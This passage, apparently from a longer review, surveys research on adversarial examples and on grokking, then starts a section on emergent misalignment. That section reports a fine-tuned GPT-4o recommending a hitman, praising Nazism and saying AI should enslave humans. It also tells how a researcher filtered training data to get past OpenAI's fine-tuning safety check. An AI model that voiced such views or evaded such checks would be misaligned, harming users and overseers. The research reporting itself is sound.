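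*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the underlying assumption more directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the paper computed where a straight path from an image crosses from one piece to the next. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them was more nonlinear than a path in a random direction. The linear account implied that they would lie on the same piece, so this result refutes the assumption as stated. It affects the arithmetic less, since a function can cross many kinks and still climb steadily, but the network's linearity can no longer be the whole explanation.

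The arithmetic also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training on photographs would produce weights that respond so strongly to patterns no person can see.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to these patterns because they help to predict the correct label. By a feature they mean any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary makes the worst change $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta$:

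$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose every pixel is 0.01 brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs, and each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Nobody could see the difference. But averaging over 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to 0.003, so the average identifies the animal more than 99.9% of the time. Darkening every pixel of a cat photograph by 0.02 reverses the answer by exploiting a pattern that is real but fragile.

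To find out whether real datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only fragile features could lead to the right answers:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always turning dogs into cats.
3. They altered the image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to the target class.
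4. They replaced the image's label with the target class, so that a person would see a dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The table gives the accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
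| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because, under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer. A network that learned only from these visible features would call real dogs cats and score close to zero on CIFAR-10, well below chance. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also applied to unaltered photographs. Accidental quirks of the first classifier would not have helped the new network classify those photographs.

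Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They took an adversarially trained network and built new images that produced nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer as the original photographs did. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted many adversarial changes. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. A network trained on the resulting images had good accuracy but almost no resistance. Since the training method was the same in both cases, this suggested that vulnerability depends partly on the data.

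The features account offers a simple explanation of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example to fool several networks. If different networks learn the same fragile pattern, reversing that pattern in an image will fool them all. The network designs that learn most from the altered images should then also be the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for the first classifier. Ilyas and colleagues found this relationship across five designs.

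### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Other researchers repeated and extended these experiments in a discussion in the online journal *Distill*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random targets. Altering a picture toward "cat" can slightly strengthen features that people can see, such as the shape of the ears. The change is too weak to make a dog look like a cat, but because the labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from even a faint correlation. Goh calculated that such features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy.

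Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly to prevent this. Under that rule, the visible features point strongly to the wrong class, and a slight alteration can't reverse them. The fixed-rule accuracies are lower but are better evidence for fragile features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more basic objection. He altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others of the same design still classified them correctly. These alterations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. With standard alterations, the new network classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. With his alterations, it classified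 only 2.5% correctly and gave the label prescribed by the rule 75.9% of the time. It had learned from the visible content and nothing useful from the alterations. Such adversarial examples are bugs, or flaws in one network's weights that reflect no general pattern in the data.

Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a dataset that, he argued, has no fragile features. It consists of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a standard image network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 could reverse its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data. Longer training made it fragile because it memorized the wrong labels, which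 Zhang and colleagues had shown large networks can easily do.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results but said they had never claimed that useful features cause every adversarial example, only that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as some come from such features. They also said that Nakkiran's alterations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as the group's explanation of transfer implied. This is a fair defense of their experiment, but it does not justify the paper's title, which rules out bugs.

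Another contributor, Eric Wallace, argued that the experiment was a case of distillation, in which one model learns by copying another. The altered images and their labels came from a classifier that had been trained on correct labels, so some of what it had learned might have passed to the new network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis, because if the alterations had carried only useless features, a network trained on them would have done badly on ordinary images.

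### Artifacts and real properties

Even if a fragile pattern predicts labels, it may not be a property of the objects in the photographs. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that it could be an artifact, meaning a pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the method of processing it. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the sun but is not part of the scene. Buckner argues that the debate had overlooked this possibility by assuming that a pattern must be either signal or noise. Artifacts of scoring and measuring tools are a related but separate problem.

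Buckner gives an example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him a visual migraine aura whenever he cycled there. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so they perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though the jagged shapes he saw were not a feature of the forest.

However, a pattern isn't necessarily an artifact just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of color receptor and can see differences in plumage that looks uniform to most people. Similarly, a network might detect real properties that people can't perceive. Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about the invented word "grue", which means green before a certain time and blue after it. All the emeralds examined so far fit "green" and "grue" equally well, so something other than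 past success must justify expecting future emeralds to be green rather than grue. Quine's answer was that evolution had shaped people to notice useful similarities. But this doesn't show that the patterns people fail to notice are useless, and a network that relies on them might make better predictions in fields such as protein folding.

The accuracies reported by Ilyas and colleagues don't show whether the predictive patterns are artifacts, because artifacts can be predictive too. Their test photographs came from the same datasets as their training photographs, so a pattern due to the way people collected or processed the pictures could have helped a model classify both.

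Buckner proposes several ways to tell the difference. Researchers could find out which design choices produce which patterns, as they did with the checkerboard textures that some image-generating networks used to produce. They could check whether very different methods detect the same pattern. They could also alter the pattern and see what else changes. If altering a suspected pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, the pattern would probably be real. Curing Buckner's migraines, by contrast, would have left the forest unchanged. This last test is hard to apply to photographs because editing a picture of a dog doesn't change the dog, so comparing different methods is more practical.

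### Do other training methods find the same features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to build one set of images with only robust features and another with only fragile ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: ordinary training with labels, matching different versions of the same image, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got from the original images.

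On CIFAR-10, the robust images kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while the fragile ones kept only 31% under the worst. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the fragile images kept 64.5% with ordinary training but 14.1% when the network learned to remove noise, while the robust images kept 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network associates it with a class.

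The comparison with a backdoor is overstated, because a planted mark doesn't help a network classify photographs that lack it. The networks in the fixed-rule experiment classified unaltered photographs, so some pattern in those photographs must have been related to their labels. A faint pattern that separates cats from dogs may be of little use to a network that learns to fill in missing patches. Whether such a pattern counts as "real" then depends on Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a feature to be useful under all the training methods.

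Li and colleagues' results on robustness are a stronger challenge. Networks trained on the supposedly robust images had hardly any resistance to adversarial examples under the other training methods, and only limited resistance under ordinary training when tested with a more reliable attack. This undermines the claim that removing fragile features from the data is enough to make a network robust.

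### Interference between features

More recent work has looked for a cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) builds on the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions to hold them. This is possible if most features are absent from most images, but the features then have to share dimensions and can interfere with one another. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, an attempt to read feature $j$ returns

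$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$$

Interference is the sum of the false readings that other active features add to a feature's own reading. An example with five features in two dimensions shows how an adversary could use it. If the features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighboring directions overlap by about 0.31. When one feature is fully active, its neighbors each read 0.31, and the network can ignore these false readings by setting a threshold of 0.5. But if an adversary fully activates both neighbors of an absent feature, that feature reads 0.62 and passes the threshold. With many features, small overlaps can add up as small shifts do in a linear score.

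Such interference can easily arise in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays manageable, but an adversary can create combinations of features that never occur in natural images.

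This account explains how a network could be vulnerable even if every feature it learned were sensible. It fits Nakkiran's bugs well, since the overlaps depend on how a particular network arranges its features. Transfer is harder to explain, because separately trained networks would need similar overlaps. The fixed-rule experiment is also difficult to explain, because a network shouldn't learn to recognize ordinary photographs from accidental interference in another network, unless the overlaps themselves reflect patterns in the data.

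### What the work has settled

The original finding also holds outside image classification. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites similar failures in object detection, language processing and speech recognition. Good performance on a test set is therefore not evidence that a network will give the same answer to two inputs that people can't tell apart. Researchers no longer accept that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets of the input space, or that they all come from overfitting.

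Adversarial examples can come from bugs or from features, and experiments have produced both kinds. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights. Nakkiran's results explain why researchers took so long to recognize both kinds. Standard attacks mostly find changes that carry useful features, so researchers who relied on them had little reason to notice the bugs.

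Researchers have not settled what the fragile features are. The fixed-rule experiment is good evidence that they exist in ordinary photographs, but they could be properties of the animals, traces of how people made the pictures, or products of how networks process the pictures. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) surveys a wide range of conjectures, and the superposition account is a later addition. Several of these explanations can be partly right at once, since one network could learn fragile patterns from its data, store them in overlapping directions and add up thousands of tiny shifts.

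## Grokking, or generalization long after memorization

Nakkiran's classifier became fragile when he trained it for longer, because it memorized wrong labels. Longer training can also help. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that memorized their training examples early but did badly on new examples for a very long time before getting nearly all of them right. They called this delayed generalization grokking. The networks and their task were simple enough that other researchers could work out in detail how one of them calculates its answers. Researchers also developed an explanation of grokking that predicted two effects nobody had reported before.

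### A late rise in test accuracy

Modular arithmetic works like the hours on a clock, where counting starts again after a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. Power and colleagues trained networks on part of the table for such an operation and tested them on the rest. Their main example was division modulo 97, which has 9,312 possible equations, and the network trained on a random half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

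The network was a small transformer with about 400,000 weights. Most large language models are also transformers. The network's accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other equations hardly improved until step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

Grokking contradicted the expectation that a network should change little once its training loss has settled at a low value, as Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. According to Power and colleagues, practitioners were used to seeing small improvements at most late in training. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that test performance usually follows training performance closely in large-scale training. Engineers also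 commonly stop training early, and in this case they would have missed the better solution.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed close together. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50% when the network had only 25 to 30% of the table. On one operation, $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted time, even with 95% of the table. It memorized the training examples, as Zhang and colleagues' networks had memorized random labels.

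Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most alternatives. They left it out of the division run to show how late generalization can begin. That run was later hard to reconcile with explanations that rely on weight decay.

### How one network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, then reverse-engineered it. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted all the training pairs, but reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

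The network turns addition into rotation. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wrap around the circle. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which rise and fall in waves as $a$ increases. It then combines the waves for the two inputs using a formula from school trigonometry:

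$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b)}{p}=\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi kb}{p}-\sin\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\sin\frac{2\pi kb}{p}$$

A similar formula gives the sine. Together they give the angle of the sum, and since a full turn leads back to the same point, the circle takes care of the modulus. The network finally compares this angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$ and adds up the results for several frequencies, apart from a weight on each:

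$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

Suppose $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$. With $k=1$, neighboring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2. The table gives the scores of all seven candidates.

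| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

At any single frequency, the correct answer scores highest, but only slightly. With $p=113$, it scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The waves for different frequencies all peak together only at the correct answer, so adding them widens the gap. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

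### Evidence from inside the network

Power and colleagues had already seen circles when they plotted the weights of networks trained on modular addition, but the plots didn't show whether the networks used the circles. Nanda and colleagues therefore measured the waves at each stage of the calculation and then altered them.

The analysis started with the embedding, the list of 128 values that the network stores for each input number. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in it, and the later stages used five of these. In the next layer, 433 of the 512 neurons each mostly followed waves of a single frequency. The score formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all candidates and input pairs.

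The alterations are stronger evidence than this good fit. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts of the scores that the formula doesn't explain mostly made the predictions worse. The neurons passed the waves on through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers. So for this one network, researchers have what Creel calls functional transparency, or knowledge of the learned algorithm.

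### Steady progress beneath the jump

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues see what had happened before test accuracy rose. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, and it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network relies less on memorized answers.

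During the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the rotation algorithm was gradually replacing memorization on the training pairs. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights also shrank sharply.

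The sudden improvement therefore came after the algorithm had formed, while weight decay was removing what the network had memorized. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains that the memorized part had added noise that spoiled the new algorithm's answers.

Nanda and colleagues hoped that similar measures would help explain sudden new abilities in larger models. However, these two measures require the final network's frequencies, which are known only after training. The measures can show that a jump had a gradual cause, but Nanda and colleagues concede that the measures can't predict when one will happen. The analysis also took a lot of manual work on a very small network.

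### Two predicted effects

Nanda and colleagues' measurements don't explain why training replaces one perfect solution with another. Varma and colleagues begin their explanation with the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards confidence as well as accuracy. With 113 possible answers, the loss is about 0.005 when the correct answer scores 10 points higher than each of the others, and about 0.0000002 when it scores 20 points higher. Larger weights give larger scores, so the loss pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down.

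Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network a circuit, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. The researchers checked this reasoning in a simulation that used two lookup tables in place of the circuits. The simulation showed grokking, but not when they made the generalizing table less efficient or let both tables be learned equally fast.

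They then asked how efficiency should depend on the amount of training data. A circuit that performs the addition already gets new examples right, so it needs no extra weight as the dataset grows. A memorizing circuit needs more because it has to store nearly every new example. With a handful of examples, though, memorizing should take less weight than adding. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

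To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on datasets large enough to make them generalize. As the datasets grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but the generalizing networks did not. The results varied considerably between random starting points.

The critical size led to the first new prediction, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset of its old data smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient, so training should bring it back and test accuracy should collapse. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new data, but here none of the data is new. The explanation also implies that the collapse should set in abruptly as the subset gets smaller, and that the strength of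 weight decay should not affect the final accuracy, since it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Experiments confirmed all of this for modular addition and gave similar results on other tasks.

The second prediction was semi-grokking. Near the critical size neither circuit has a clear advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture of the two and middling test accuracy. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least 6 clearly ended this way. In one example, test accuracy rose late and settled at 83%. Many other runs stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training.

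Ungrokking is a much better test of the explanation than semi-grokking. If test accuracy had stayed high on the smaller dataset, or had depended on the strength of weight decay, that would have cast serious doubt on the explanation. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking, because training near the critical size might also settle on a single circuit. Failing to observe semi-grokking would therefore have been only weak evidence against the theory.

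Their explanation has a larger gap, because the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is therefore incomplete, and suspect that training itself also tends to favor efficient circuits. They also leave open why generalizing circuits develop more slowly.

### Rounding errors

Networks could grok without weight decay on larger datasets but seemed to need it on smaller ones. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this puzzling difference to computer arithmetic. Once a network gets every training example right, it can reduce the loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which doesn't change its answers. In their experiments, training soon consisted mostly of this scaling, especially in the output layer.

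The scores then grow until the correct answer's lead is so large that the other answers' contribution to the loss is lost to rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. If the correct answer's score is 30 higher than each of 112 others, the others add only about 0.00000000001 in total, so the computed loss is exactly zero. Training on that example then no longer raises the score of its correct answer. When this happens to enough examples, generalization stops. Small datasets are easier to fit, so training on them reaches this point sooner, sometimes before test accuracy has improved.

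Prieto and colleagues tested this by varying the precision of the arithmetic. Using 64-bit numbers delayed the problem and let test accuracy rise further, while using 16-bit numbers made it appear earlier. They also replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows linearly, and networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without weight decay. The failure to grok was partly caused by rounding, as were the varying answers of language models at temperature zero.

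Rounding doesn't explain the delay itself, since the repaired networks still generalized late. Prieto and colleagues attributed the delay to the useless growth of the scores. To test this, they removed the part of each training step that only rescales the weights. The networks then generalized without first overfitting, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

These results also correct the earlier accounts. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights shrank as test accuracy rose, but in the repaired networks they grew substantially. Grokking therefore does not require the weights to shrink, and weight decay may work mainly by limiting the growth of the scores.

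### The same curve from other causes

Changing how the data represent the numbers can prevent grokking. Each number usually enters the network as a list of 113 values, all zero except one. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 zeros and ones, training and test accuracy rose together. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) induced grokking by adding input dimensions that contained spurious information. Grokking seems to depend less on the task being modular addition than on the examples being easy to memorize.

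In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, cases of grokking outside arithmetic depend on starting the network with much larger weights than usual, and studies that don't do this report ordinary generalization.

Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Miller and colleagues found it in linear regression, and Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that it occurs in ridge regression and that the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. A model with two weights shows how the delay can arise. Suppose the model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the correct answer is $x_1$, and every training example has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. The weights start at 0 and 5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the strength of weight decay is 0.001.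 The first weight closes about 10% of its remaining gap at each step, so the error on the training data falls to a hundredth of its original size in about 44 steps. The second weight has no effect on the training predictions, so it shrinks only through weight decay, by 0.01% per step, and takes about 46,000 steps to fall to a hundredth of its original value.

This example also shows why the choice of metric matters. On a test input with $x_1=x_2=1$, the model's error shrinks gradually after the first few dozen steps. But if only predictions within 0.1 of the right answer count as correct, accuracy is zero for about 39,000 steps and then jumps to 100%. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite a similar finding that plots of a neural network's loss can be less remarkable than plots of its accuracy. The metric can't explain everything, though, because test loss also fell suddenly in Nanda and colleagues'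 network, and in the division run it rose for a long time before it fell.

The model with two weights can generalize late even though no circuit forms and no algorithm replaces another, and the delay disappears if the second weight starts at zero. The learning curve alone therefore can't establish that a network has gone through the phases that Nanda and colleagues observed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also warns that the delay can have different causes even when the curves look similar. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found that support for the explanations varies across tasks, network designs and training settings. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still treats the length of the delay as a question that earlier work on circuits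 left open.

### The search in large language models

Language models usually see each training text only about once, so they don't first fit a fixed set of examples and then keep training on it. Researchers also test them on tasks other than the text prediction they were trained to do. Because of these differences, anyone looking for grokking in language models has to redefine it.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints from the training of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalization with questions on math, code, common sense and specialist subjects, after lightly fine-tuning each checkpoint with LoRA to follow instructions. The model as a whole never switched from memorizing to generalizing. But they also paired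 groups of training texts with groups of similar questions. In the math pairs they show, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the texts had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model had memorized later.

The way Li and colleagues chose the questions weakens this evidence. They focused on questions that the model answered correctly and consistently by the end of training, and grouped them by when it began to do so. Each group was therefore likely to show a sharp rise in accuracy at some point, whatever the cause. A low loss on a text also doesn't have to mean memorization in the ordinary sense, because it can reflect a form of generalization. Li and colleagues note that the loss on a text may settle before the model has seen it, since the model can combine what it has learned from other texts.

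*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies grammar, using the model's exposure to the training text to construct substitutes for a training set and a test set. Accuracy consistently became high on the substitute training set before it did on the substitute test set. This delay is real, but how closely it compares to grokking depends on how well the substitutes represent actual training and test sets.

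Varma and colleagues' explanation gives a reason to expect that language models won't generalize in a single jump. A sharp transition requires one group of inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and one group of efficient circuits that are learned slowly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, as part of their case that it has little practical relevance. The two studies of language models don't contradict them, since both had to change the definition of grokking.

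### From one network to others

Networks that learn the same modular addition task can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes to the next stage. It can multiply values from different inputs, as the trigonometric formula requires. With ordinary attention, the network used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. When they fixed attention at a constant value, the network still arranged the numbers on circles but used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

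The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two input numbers inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the center, so the line identifies the answer. The calculation needs absolute values but no multiplication of the inputs, and simple neurons can produce absolute values easily. For each frequency, the score of a candidate is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

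The first factor makes the score depend on the difference between the inputs. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and with $k=1$ the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the center.

The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores of the network without working attention, compared with 75% for the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this network's circles, its overall accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts, as the formula implies. They also trained a series of new networks with gradually increasing attention and found a sharp switch from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, the switch occurred at a higher level of attention.

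Many networks apparently used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for a circular arrangement of the numbers. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was about 6 to 12%. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of the others for later work.

Still, the rotation algorithm appears in more than one network. Nanda and colleagues found broadly consistent results with other moduli and other numbers of layers, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found similar algorithms in networks whose weights can take only two or three values. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the idea to other operations, such as combining permutations, but Stander and colleagues later argued that networks solve these tasks differently. Progress measures don't automatically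 carry over between tasks either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) needed one measure for modular addition and another for modular multiplication.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions to modular addition. If this is right, two networks can implement the same algorithm with different circuits, so predicting the effect of removing a particular neuron would still require studying the specific network it belongs to.

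Nanda and colleagues proved that training can produce an exact algorithm that nobody wrote, and that the algorithm can develop for thousands of epochs with no visible effect on test accuracy. Researchers can't infer from their account which algorithm another network uses, even if that network performs the same task with the same perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues made the algorithm easier to identify with two measures that automatically sort networks into Clocks and Pizzas, but such measures can only detect algorithms that somebody has already worked out.

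## Emergent misalignment

The grokking networks generalized within the single task they trained on, but fine-tuning can change how a language model behaves on subjects that its new training data never mention. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and that it then sometimes recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans when asked about other subjects. They named this effect emergent misalignment, after researchers' term for behavior that conflicts with human values. Researchers have since learned to strengthen, weaken and hide the effect, but they still disagree about what fine-tuning changes inside the model.

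### Insecure code and hostile answers

The training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The answers contained only code, with no mention of the flaw. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as intended.

The team also asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested she consider hiring a hitman. On average, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Because the team had selected these eight questions, it also tested 48 others fixed in advance, and about 6% of those answers were misaligned.

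*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, extended the work. Weaker OpenAI models hardly showed the effect, while GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about half the time.

These rates depend on a scoring procedure described in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. An unmodified GPT-4o rated how well each answer agreed with human values, from 0 to 100. The score is the average of the ratings it might have given, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if GPT-4o gives a 60% probability to 20 and 40% to 50, the score is 32. Answers that score below 30 count as misaligned, so this one would not, but it would if the cutoff were 35. A second rating filters out incoherent answers.

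### A low-priority experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues describe the finding as coincidental. They were studying whether a language model can describe habits it picked up in fine-tuning, and one idea was to train a model to write insecure code and then ask it about that code. The first attempt failed because OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file. In late 2024, while the team was adding experiments to a paper it had already submitted, Betley tried again, though he had other priorities. He removed examples with telltale names such as "evil_payload", had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each remaining example looked, and searched for the cutoff that kept the most examples and still passed the check.

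The plan was to ask the model about its code. Betley also asked it how well aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a much lower score than the original model gave itself. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. But when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

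The researchers could easily have missed the effect. In its final wording, that question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so it would take 14 tries to have an even chance of seeing one. A stricter check might also have hidden the effect by leaving fewer training examples, since the effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000.

A reader downloaded the team's fine-tuned version of Qwen-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, sampled eight answers, and found nothing wrong with them. The team had measured a 5% rate of misaligned answers for this model, and at that rate eight answers will all look normal about two times in three. One of the researchers advised sampling about 100 answers to each question, and the reader later got misaligned answers too.

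### What researchers expected

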